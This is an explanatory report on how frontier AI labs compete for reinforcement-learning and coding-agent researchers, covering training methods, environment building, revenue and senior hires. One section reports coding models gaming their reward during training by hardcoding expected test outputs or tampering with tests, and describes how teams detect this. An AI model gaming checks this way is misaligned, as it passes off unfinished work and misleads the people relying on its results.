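# Competition Among AI Labs for Reinforcement Learning and Coding-Agent Researchers

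## Who is competing for whom?

The few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are known as frontier labs, and they compete to hire people who know how to train such models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft and a number of young companies bid for the same people. These employers especially want experience with reinforcement learning and coding agents. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps with little human help.

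The rival labs are unusually interconnected. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes how they invest in one another, buy one another's services, rent from the same cloud providers and recruit from the same small pool of researchers. As a result, they often hire senior staff away from one another.

### Pre-training and post-training

Most of these researchers work on one of two stages in making a language model. In the first, pre-training, the model receives a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the correct fragment slightly more likely. After trillions of steps, the model has picked up grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason, but it only continues the text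 it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions. A full-sized run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a lab can do only a few. Pre-training specialists run small versions and extrapolate from them, choose the mix of data, and keep the machines working together when some fail.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. Staff show the model examples of good answers, use ratings to push it towards answers that people prefer, and then apply reinforcement learning to tasks that software can score, such as writing a program that must pass tests. This stage can matter more than model size. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion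 parameters but had not had this training. Coding agents owe much of their skill to post-training, and most reinforcement learning specialists work on it.

### The jobs

A research scientist usually has a doctorate, proposes ways to train or test models, and designs the experiments. A research engineer builds the software for those experiments and runs them on large clusters of chips. Many labs combine the two roles under the title "member of technical staff". Deep Cogito, a startup that has advertised for "Technical Staff, Superintelligence", tells applicants that the line between a research insight and an engineering breakthrough is blurry. It expects each person to contribute at every stage, from choosing training data to managing the chips and evaluating the result. A technical lead directs a group and has a large say in which experiments get computing power.

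Job titles are only a loose guide to who is competing for whom. Fast AI Jobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes* lists that post at the London startup Ineffable Intelligence under software engineering, although the company's research depends on artificial worlds for its systems to learn in. Titles can also be part of the offer. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that six new hires had become "cofounders" by September 2026, about ten months after the company's incorporation. The company's spokesperson said that the investor who had set it up on paper was not a cofounder.

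Research differs from ordinary software work mainly in how little anyone knows beforehand. A software engineer can usually say what a program should do and check that it does. When a training run disappoints, the cause may be a bad idea, a bug, poor data or one badly chosen setting, and finding out which takes more runs, using computing time that colleagues also want. Employers are paying for judgement about which experiments are worth running, and a few people with good judgement can change what a great many chips are used for.

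### What each kind of employer offers

Universities offer researchers the most freedom but have the least money. They pay far less than AI companies, and few departments can train a model anywhere near frontier size. But professors can choose their own problems and publish their results, which is also how academics build their careers. Some researchers work in both academia and industry. David Silver, who founded Ineffable, was both a professor at University College London and head of reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, as Fortune (2026) noted when he left DeepMind.

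Large technology firms can pay for research out of an existing business. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this a selling point in a June 2025 staff memo, writing that Meta's business could support "significantly more compute [computing power] than smaller labs" (quoted in AIwire, 2025). But even Meta's money is limited. *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, had fallen 91% to $784 million by its July 2026 results.

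The parent company's interests also shape the research, most clearly at Microsoft. Until late 2025, its contract with OpenAI barred it from independently pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work. Fortune (2025) reported that the contract also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. A researcher who wanted to train the largest possible models therefore had little reason to join Microsoft, whatever the salary.

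Frontier labs combine very large computing resources with a single overriding purpose, and their staff work on models that millions of people use. Google DeepMind does so inside a large technology firm. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been able to offer shares that might rise steeply in value, and Axios found that some candidates wanted such equity ahead of a possible stock-market listing. Researchers who join these labs usually give up openness, because a training method that works is a commercial secret. They also have less control over the research agenda than professors do, because so much of the effort goes into one family of models.

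The fourth kind of employer is the research startup, a young company started by well-known researchers. Investors fund it mainly for its research, often before it has a product. Kahn uses the industry's term, "neolabs", and names Ineffable, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Former OpenAI leaders co-founded the last two. The main attraction is control over the research agenda. Safe Superintelligence describes itself as having "one goal and one product". Early staff can also own a larger share of the company than they could expect at an established lab.

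Computing power is the weak point even for the richest of these startups. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $5 billion, but still depends on Google Cloud, which it chose to supply its machines, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Google is also an investor, according to the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank that invested $20 million itself. Smaller startups have a harder time. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* calls the need for specialist hardware a critical hurdle and announces time on public supercomputers for six other young companies.

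### What companies mean by a "superintelligence team"

Since 2025, several employers have recruited for teams with "superintelligence" in the name. The word describes the goal of building AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual work, though companies define the details differently.

Meta applies the label "superintelligence" to a large part of the company. Zuckerberg's 2025 memo, which Fortune (2025) published in full, put all of Meta's model, product and fundamental research teams under the name Meta Superintelligence Labs, along with a new lab for the next generation of models. This created an operation of thousands of people, Fortune (2025) reported that August, and many of them presumably work on something other than superintelligence. Meta's goal is "personal superintelligence". In the August 2026 Meta essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote of "superintelligence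 beyond human capacity" and described an agent for every person that works around the clock on health, career, finances and hobbies. Press accounts have sometimes defined superintelligence less strictly. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta 'Superintelligence' Group, More Hires* (2025) described it as systems that do tasks "as well as or even better than humans", which would include much of what others call AGI.

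Microsoft formed its MAI Superintelligence Team in November 2025, after renegotiating its contract with OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, leads the team, and chief scientist Karén Simonyan moved to it, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) defined superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks, but said Microsoft wanted controllable systems that "tend towards the domain specific". His leading example was a diagnostic system that solved 85% of a medical journal's published case challenges, against about 20% for human doctors. That system is nowhere near superintelligence as he defined it, but it is a step towards the narrower, medical kind. The team's output has been more ordinary. When Suleyman announced in June 2026 that Microsoft was building a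 "superintelligence lab", the announcement included seven models for tasks such as transcription, image-making and coding.

Ineffable is the most literal of the three about pursuing superintelligence. In a post quoted by Crowdfund Insider (2026), the company wrote that it was gathering engineers and researchers "to make first contact with superintelligence". It plans to build a "superlearner", a system that acquires all its knowledge from its own experience. Huang and Lin, who write as investors in the company, explain in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that this rules out pre-training and imitating people. Their main evidence comes from the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned only by playing against itself, reached a rating above 5,000, while its predecessor, which had started from human games, had reached about 3,700. But Go has fixed rules and a definite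 winner, and most of what people would want from a superintelligence has neither. Anyone who joins Ineffable is betting that the method will work there too.

Fletcher and Khan (2026) argue in *Pathways to AGI* that companies' definitions of AGI are political instruments that direct attention to certain capabilities and legitimize the company's existing business. The same seems true of superintelligence. Meta, which has billions of consumers, wants a personal kind, while Microsoft, which sells to hospitals and corporations, wants a controllable one. The companies' statements about superintelligence are also recruiting material. Suleyman listed recruitment among the obstacles to the plan and ended the essay by inviting "low ego" people to apply.

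"Superintelligence" is a technical subject as well as a marketing term. In the essay *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026), a research scientist at Google DeepMind, describes four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among AI agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. A job on a team named for superintelligence could involve any of these routes or an ordinary product.

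### Hiring before 2025

This contest has a history of more than a decade, and several of its present features appeared early.

In December 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, auctioned a company that consisted of himself and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The company had no product, so the buyers were bidding for the three researchers and what they knew. That autumn their neural network, a program that learns from examples through layers of simple connected units, had won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), Baidu, Google, Microsoft and the then little-known DeepMind bid by email, and Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and chose Google.

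A company can hire a whole group at once, as Uber did in 2015. It hired about 40 researchers and engineers from Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center to work on self-driving cars, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that May. The university had announced a partnership with Uber only months earlier.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, but it still had to compete on pay. It paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to tax filings reported by Metz in *The New York Times* in 2018. Sutskever said that other employers had offered him several times as much, so OpenAI's mission, or something else about it, evidently also influenced his choice.

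OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 intensified the competition by showing how large the market for language models could be. Openness also declined. When OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. That November, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff of their startup, Inflection AI, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, largely to license its technology. Google made a similar deal with the startup Character.AI that August. In these licence-and-hire deals, the large company hires the people it wants, while the startup continues to exist as a legal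 entity.

### Where, why and with what effect

News of a departure often mixes together where researchers go, why they go, and what difference it makes, but the evidence for each can differ in strength. In the case of Lilian Weng's move in 2026, reporting can establish where she went. Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, announced her departure, and within days, according to Axios, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

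Weng explained her move by saying that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position. According to the same account, researchers in general weigh money, computing power, influence and status, and some worry that AI will soon automate the skills that make them expensive. Outsiders can rarely tell how much each motive counted in a single decision such as hers.

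The effect on either company is even harder to know, because it depends on what would have happened if she had stayed, who took over her work, and how much of her knowledge her colleagues already had. Kahn notes that a run of departures has contributed to a perception that Google DeepMind is struggling. It may be, but a list of departures isn't enough to establish that without some measure of what the lab then failed to do.

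## Why is experience with reinforcement learning and coding agents scarce?

The basic method for training a coding agent is public, and a good programmer could follow it, but far fewer people have made it work on a frontier-size model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI increased its computing power for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3. Hardly anyone could have practised on that scale before 2024.

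Kourabi and Patel (2026) say in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. If they are right, about 18 months of the company's progress came from post-training alone.

### How the training works

Details differ between labs, but the training usually repeats these steps:

1. The lab chooses a task, such as a real bug from an open-source project. It gives the model a description of the bug, a copy of the faulty code, and tools to search, edit and run that code.
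2. The model makes several separate attempts. It picks its words and actions partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. Software tests the code from each attempt. The usual rule, which *SERA* (2026) sets out for the benchmark SWE-bench, counts a bug as fixed if the tests that used to fail now pass and no test that used to pass now fails. In the simplest scheme a fix scores 1 and anything else scores 0.
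4. The training software compares each score with the average for the group. The result is the attempt's "advantage", which is positive for better-than-average attempts and negative for worse ones.
5. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. The model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely to repeat what it did in the others.
6. The updated model moves on to more tasks.

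Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at a bug fix and two of them pass. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, is 0.433. A common formula is

advantage = (score − mean) / standard deviation

Each pass therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Passes are rarer than failures, so each one has three times as much influence on the model's update.

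The algorithm makes the whole attempt more or less likely, and an attempt may contain hundreds of actions. If the model finds the cause of a bug but makes a mistake in the last line, the algorithm makes both the correct diagnosis and the mistake less likely. It can separate the good steps from the bad ones only over a great many attempts.

Some teams change the formula. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, does not divide by the standard deviation, so a pass in this example would get +0.75 and a failure −0.25. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), when every attempt in a group is equally correct, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies trivial differences in behaviour. Khatri and colleagues tried both versions, mainly on mathematics problems, and found little difference in performance.

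If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from attempts the lab has paid for. Choosing tasks is therefore a skill. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, all eight independent attempts will fail in about 85% of groups. If it solves a task 95% of the time, all eight will pass in about 66% of groups. At a 25% solve rate, only about 10% of groups will have identical scores.

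The right difficulty also changes as the model improves, so tasks that suit it early in a run can become too easy later. Khatri and colleagues stopped using any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time, which improved the final model. Cursor shifts to harder tasks late in training, judging difficulty partly by how long the model spends thinking.

### Building environments

Each task needs an RL environment, which combines it with the tools to attempt it and an automatic way to score the result. The millions of code changes that programmers have recorded on the code-sharing site GitHub could provide the raw material. But getting someone else's old project to run is often frustrating, and a lab has to do it tens of thousands of times.

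Kourabi and Patel describe an open pipeline, SWE-rebench, that started with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than 5%. The pipeline dropped changes that lacked tests or a clear description. For the rest, a language model worked out how to install the project, and software checked that some tests failed before the original programmer's fix and passed after it.

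A task can run without errors and still be a bad one. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) says that a stable score depends on the right supporting software, repeatable test results, and a description that matches what the tests check. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a task whose description required checking a version's full identifying code, while its test used only the first seven characters. They class the task as unsolvable, and a model training on it would learn nothing useful.

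The KwaiKAT Team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou argues in its *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) that a shortage of environments and reliable scores holds coding agents back more than model size does. The team found that simple checks can accept environments in which the intended tests never run. Its AI agents therefore build each environment, inspect the detailed test results, and accept it only if more than 90% of the expected tests are present and the results repeat. Templates and a library of past successes raised the agents' success rate at building environments from 16.5% to 57.2%. The team built more than 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages.

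Fu and colleagues spent $891,000 building 45,320 environments and another $576,000 running models in them and selecting those of useful difficulty. They kept about 9,000.

Labs also buy environments. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell them, and say a working copy of a website for agents to practise on costs about $20,000. Coding environments are in the highest demand. The two analysts believe some buyers have acquired defunct startups just to turn their private code into tasks.

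### Noticing when a model games its score

Reinforcement learning encourages whatever raises the score, and a model can pass the tests without fixing the bug. It can write code that returns exactly the answers the tests expect, or it can tamper with the tests. The KwaiKAT Team found both among the attempts that passed. The team also deletes each project's history before training, because it may contain the original programmer's fix.

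Gaming is easy to miss because the score goes up, as it does when training goes well. Someone has to look at what the model did and recognize bad work that passes. The KwaiKAT Team uses fixed rules to throw out attempts that exploit the tests. It then grades the rest on how the model worked, including whether it explored the code before editing and checked its fix properly.

Training can also produce bad habits that are less like cheating. The Cursor Research Team saw its model start to leave long trains of thought in code comments, or stop using any tool except the command line. The team watches for such habits during a run and sometimes adds a reward or penalty to correct them. But the model can also exploit each addition, and deciding when to intervene takes judgement.

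AI agents that build environments can take shortcuts too. Fu and colleagues use a separate agent to check that a scoring script runs the tests and doesn't just contain a fixed result.

### Keeping a long run stable

Large runs usually generate attempts on one group of chips and update the model on another, with different software on each. The two programs do arithmetic slightly differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same word. The update depends on the ratio between these probabilities, and small errors in it can seriously harm training. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the last layer of their model, the pass rate the model was approaching rose from 52% to 61%. Cursor found that a faster, approximate form of division ruined training after roughly a hundred updates when used in one part of its system, but did no harm in another.

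Timing causes problems as well, because one attempt at a coding task may finish in a few steps while another takes hundreds. If every chip waited for the slowest attempt, many would sit idle. Labs therefore keep updating the model and send the new parameters to chips that are still working on an attempt, so a single attempt may come partly from an older version and partly from a newer one. If the versions differ too much, the updates become unreliable. Khatri and colleagues got the best results by letting the updates run at most eight training steps ahead.

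Training coding agents also requires infrastructure to run their code. Cursor's main run used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. Each cluster could start more than 500 isolated virtual machines a second and manage hundreds of thousands of them. Supporting services failed many times, sometimes completely, but training continued because the engineers had planned for such failures. Much of this work is closer to running a large cloud service than to machine learning research, which helps explain why labs want people who can do both.

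### What the papers leave out

Companies and universities have published formulas, methods for building environments and even the arithmetic settings that worked for them, but these recipes disagree. Cursor never trains on the same task twice, while Khatri and colleagues trained on the same tasks repeatedly. They call the methodology of scaling up reinforcement learning "more art than science".

Their study tried to make it more of a science by fitting a curve to the way performance grows with computing power:

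R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after the run has used an amount C of computing power, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the computing power needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. A method with a low C_mid and a low A will look good early but fall behind later. Small experiments can therefore favor the wrong method, and the researchers found that this does happen.

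The curve lets a team spot the better method sooner, but doing so still takes a lot of computing power, measured in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Khatri and colleagues accurately predicted the second half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from the first half. Their study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, and they generally left the first 1,500 or so GPU-hours of each run out of the calculation because including them made the curves less stable.

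Smaller developers do reinforcement learning on a much smaller scale. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, lists 763 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning run behind the released version. Eight chips could complete that run in four days, but would need about 17 months for the 100,000-GPU-hour run. A team with only 763 GPU-hours would run out of compute before reaching the part of the curve that Khatri and colleagues used for prediction.

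The figure of 763 hours also leaves out tests, discarded runs and retries, where researchers do much of their learning. Someone who has only the final recipe doesn't know which of the obvious alternatives fail, or what a run looks like shortly before it goes wrong. People gain this tacit knowledge by doing the work and find it hard to write down. Researchers in China speak of "recipes", according to Wallstreetcn's *From 5,000 Yuan a Day for Interns to 100-Million-Yuan Salaries* (2026, in Chinese), and companies hire people to get them. A recruiter told the outlet that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training. That is a guess from someone who profits from scarcity, and there doesn't seem to be a reliable count of people who can lead reinforcement learning at full scale.

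Few people outside the labs can get this practice. Khatri and colleagues write that the dependence on large experiments sidelines most academics. The work for their own paper took place at Meta, although Khatri's university was the University of Texas at Austin. Reinforcement learning environments are also hard to get, because most companies that make them sell them to labs under exclusive contracts and keep them private.

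### Why coding matters so much

Coding suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check the result. Kourabi and Patel point out that a model can attempt a coding task 64 times and get a score each time at trivial cost, while one biology experiment may take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Mathematics problems are also easy to check, but far fewer customers will pay for solutions.

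Customers pay a great deal for coding agents. Annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) for Anthropic's Claude Code was about $15.1 billion on August 10, 2026, up from roughly $2.5 billion in February, according to DoNews' *Is Codex Starting to Turn the Tables on Claude Code?* (2026, in Chinese). The August figure is an estimate by an outside tracking firm, TickerTrends, which also found that growth had slowed to about 5% over four weeks. Anthropic's own filing put annualized revenue for the whole company at $81 billion as of October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The two dates are too far apart to calculate Claude Code's exact share, but it was clearly a large business.

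OpenAI's rival product, Codex, has gained users quickly. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June. In August, the head of Codex announced more than 20 million users, DoNews reported. By mid-October, Codex and a related product, ChatGPT Work, had more than 40 million users between them, according to the AI-generated summary of Sina Tech's *Tibo's Codex Comeback* (2026, in Chinese). In June, about a fifth of Codex users were office workers other than programmers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of programmers. OpenAI is using Codex to compete with Anthropic for business customers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026), which cited Reuters.

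Coding agents also speed up the labs' own work, because so much AI research consists of writing and fixing software. Claude now writes 90% of its own code, according to the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on Anthropic's stock-market filing. That doesn't make research ten times faster, because people still have to decide what to try and wait for chips. But Anthropic seems to be counting on the effect growing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A researcher who improves a coding agent may therefore be worth more to a lab than product sales alone would suggest, because the improved agent can also speed up the next round of research.

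### Is the skill spreading?

There is a good case that the scarcity won't last. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights (parameters) anyone can download, by training it further on code and then applying reinforcement learning. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, 58.2% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and 63.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. So a company without a frontier model of its own nearly matched the best coding agents of early 2026.

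The gain looks smaller on the public benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, where Composer 2 scored 73.7%. The developers of Kimi K2.5 had already reported 73.0% for their model, though Cursor measured only 65.1% with its own setup. Cursor also had advantages that most outsiders lack, because it could design training tasks around what its customers do and train the model with the tools it would use in the finished product. Kourabi and Patel think such user data allowed Cursor and Windsurf, a rival whose leaders Google hired in 2025, to train competitive models without a lab's resources.

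Environments are becoming easier to get. *SWE-MILE* (2026) reviews several open collections, one of which creates tens of thousands of tasks by planting bugs in real projects. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, recently used about as many to train its V3.2 model (24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel). *SWE-World* (2026) replaces working environments with one model that predicts what would happen if the agent ran its code and another that predicts the score. Agents trained this way performed about as well on a standard benchmark as agents that had run real code. This would be a big saving if it holds up in longer runs, but a predicted score may also be easier to game than a real test.

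AI tools are also taking over some of the skilled work. Agents did most of the building for Fu and colleagues and for the KwaiKAT Team, work that would once have needed many engineers. Among the models the KwaiKAT Team compared, its own ranked second to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at fixing problems in whole software projects. The small Indic model relied on Nvidia's ready-made software for reinforcement learning. People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Wallstreetcn reports that a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 joined its Chinese rival Moonshot AI and worked mainly on post-training for coding agents, one of Zhipu's strengths.

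Ordinary competence therefore seems unlikely to stay scarce. A capable team can now download a strong model, find thousands of tasks and train a useful coding agent, and many more teams will probably do so. Experience of leading the largest training runs is more likely to stay scarce, because only a few companies can pay for them and each run needs only a few people in charge. Papers and AI tools may make those people more productive, but they don't create many more chances to lead such runs.

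Even that experience loses value with time. Knowing why a run failed in 2024 is worth less once someone publishes the fix, as Khatri and colleagues did for several common problems. Rivals will pay most for knowledge of the latest runs, and the people who have it are usually still working for a competitor.

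## Where have senior researchers moved since 2025?

Meta tried most openly to hire these researchers from competitors. In the spring of 2025, its new Llama 4 models disappointed users, and the largest, Behemoth, was late. When Fortune published Zuckerberg's memo, it noted that Meta also had no model that reasoned step by step before answering, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek all had one. Zuckerberg responded by recruiting from the companies that were ahead. By the following summer, some of those recruits had left Meta, and the best-known departures were from Google DeepMind.

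### Meta's hiring drive

Meta hired managers first. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its AI work. Nat Friedman, an investor and former head of GitHub, joined as co-leader. Meta also tried to buy the startup Safe Superintelligence and failed, but hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross.

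Researchers followed within weeks. Computer vision specialists Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai left OpenAI for Meta together in late June. They had opened OpenAI's Zurich office only in late 2024, after working at Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025). (The headline should refer to the superintelligence lab, not a "superalignment team".) Beyer confirmed the move and planned to stay in Zurich.

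Zuckerberg named 11 more researchers in his June 30 memo. *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025) counts seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the startup Sesame. The table summarizes the work he credited to each.

| Researcher | Previous employer | Work credited in the memo | RL, post-training or coding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) | Yes |
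| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | Led post-training for models that handle images and sound | Yes |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | Led a post-training group | Yes |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini | Yes |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | Several models, and reasoning for the web-browsing agent Operator | Partly, through reasoning models |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Led pre-training for Gemini and reasoning for Gemini 2.5 | Partly, through reasoning models |
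| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | Led the perception team; worked on o3 and o4-mini | Partly, through reasoning models |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | Led work on synthetic data; worked on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o3 | Partly, through reasoning models |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | Image generation | No |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Inference (running finished models efficiently) | No |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame | Technical lead for the voice assistant Maya | No |

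Four of the 11 hires had worked directly on reinforcement learning, post-training or coding. Another four had helped build reasoning models, which labs train largely with reinforcement learning, though they may have worked on other parts of those models. So Meta was hiring people with the experience it lacked, along with a good deal of other expertise. The memo was also meant to impress the staff who read it. It credits four of the hires with work on o3, which had many more contributors.

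Ruoming Pang, who had led the team that built Apple's AI models, left for Meta in the first full week of July 2025, and Yuanzhi Li joined from OpenAI at the same time, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Fortune (2025). Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung left OpenAI for Meta in the middle of the month. Wei had focused on reinforcement learning and worked on o3 and Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Chung had worked on reasoning and agents, including the o1 model. The two had also moved together from Google to OpenAI in 2023.

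Accounts differ on how much this hurt OpenAI. Altman had said on a podcast earlier in June that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted an offer from Meta. Later that month Yu, Ren, Bi and Zhao left, and Cheng Lu, an OpenAI engineer, called their departure a "huge loss" in a since-deleted post. Lu's post is probably the more candid statement, since a chief executive has good reason to play down such losses, but Lu was also writing about colleagues in the heat of the moment.

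### Who left Meta

Avi Verma and Ethan Knight were among the first to leave Meta. Both returned to OpenAI in August 2025 after less than a month, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025), which cited Wired. Rishabh Agarwal, a reinforcement learning researcher who had joined Meta in April, announced that he was leaving too. Chaya Nayak, who had worked on generative AI at Meta for years, also went to OpenAI.

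Meta replied that only Knight had belonged to TBD Lab, the small group that builds its largest models, while Verma and Agarwal had worked in the wider superintelligence organization. The distinction matters, though The Decoder dismissed it as hair-splitting. The wider organization had thousands of people, and an employer of that size loses some every month, so losing Knight from the small group within weeks was more embarrassing than losing the other two.

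Meta may have nearly lost Zhao, which would have been a much bigger loss. In late July, it named him chief scientist of its superintelligence group (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*). A month later, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Zhao had threatened to return to OpenAI and had even signed the paperwork, and that Meta gave him the title in response. A Meta spokesperson said Zhao had cofounded the lab and been one of its leaders from the start. Both accounts could be true, because Zhao could have led the lab informally and still demanded the title.

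Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's fundamental research group in 2013, also left. He reported to Wang after the reorganization, and announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start a company. In February 2026, Pang moved to OpenAI after about seven months at Meta, where he had overseen infrastructure, the machines and software used for training runs. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the hire to The Information, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*.

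None of these people was among the 11 in Zuckerberg's memo, so their early exits aren't evidence that the original team broke up. But the exits do show that Meta had to keep recruiting to maintain its position, and it was still hiring from OpenAI in August 2026.

### The leaders of coding agents

Companies that make coding agents were hiring from one another during the same weeks. In early July 2025 Anysphere, which makes Cursor, hired Boris Cherny and Cat Wu, the two leaders of Claude Code. *Companies Spend More On Cursor, Less on Engineers* (Holmes and McLaughlin) treated the hire as a sign that competition in AI coding was intensifying. Mascarenhas (2025) reported in The Information that Cherny and Wu were back at Anthropic two weeks later. The episode was awkward for both companies because Cursor ran largely on Anthropic's models, which made Anysphere a major customer as well as a competitor.

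Claude Code was then a few months old, and it later became the multibillion-dollar business described above. No one knows how much of that growth depended on two people, but new products often lose direction when their leaders leave for a competitor, and Anthropic evidently thought these two were worth winning back.

In July 2025, after OpenAI's talks to buy Windsurf collapsed, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its cofounder Douglas Chen and some of its researchers to work on coding agents at Google DeepMind. Google reportedly paid about $2.4 billion for the hires and a licence to Windsurf's technology. Most of Windsurf's staff were not part of the deal, and Cognition, another maker of coding agents, bought the rest of the company a few days later.

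Elon Musk's company xAI also hired two senior leaders from Cursor, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, to catch up on coding, according to Woo and Wayt's *XAI Hires Two Senior Leaders From Cursor to Catch Up on Coding*. xAI already had its own large models and the chips to train them, but it apparently also valued experience of what programmers want from an agent and how agents fail in daily use.

### Anthropic's hires and Google's losses

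On May 19, 2026, Andrej Karpathy announced that he had joined Anthropic. He had left OpenAI two years earlier to start an education company, Eureka Labs, though some headlines called his move to Anthropic a defection from OpenAI. Karpathy was one of OpenAI's founding members in 2015, later ran AI at Tesla, and returned to OpenAI in 2023.

Andrej Karpathy's new job at Anthropic is in pre-training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), but it depends on coding agents. Anthropic says he is starting a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. He had tried the idea on a small scale in March. *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of 'vibe coding'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how he left an agent to experiment with a small language model's training code for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements,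 which cut training time by 11% when Karpathy applied them to a larger model. Sorting researchers by stage of training would group him with pre-training specialists and obscure the relevance of his experience with agents.

Google DeepMind's losses drew wide attention the following month. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of the Gemini models, announced on June 17 that he was joining OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). Shazeer co-invented the Transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models, and is best known for work on model design and pre-training. He first left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI. Google brought him back with part of his team less than two years before his move to OpenAI, in a 2024 deal that reportedly cost $2.7 billion.

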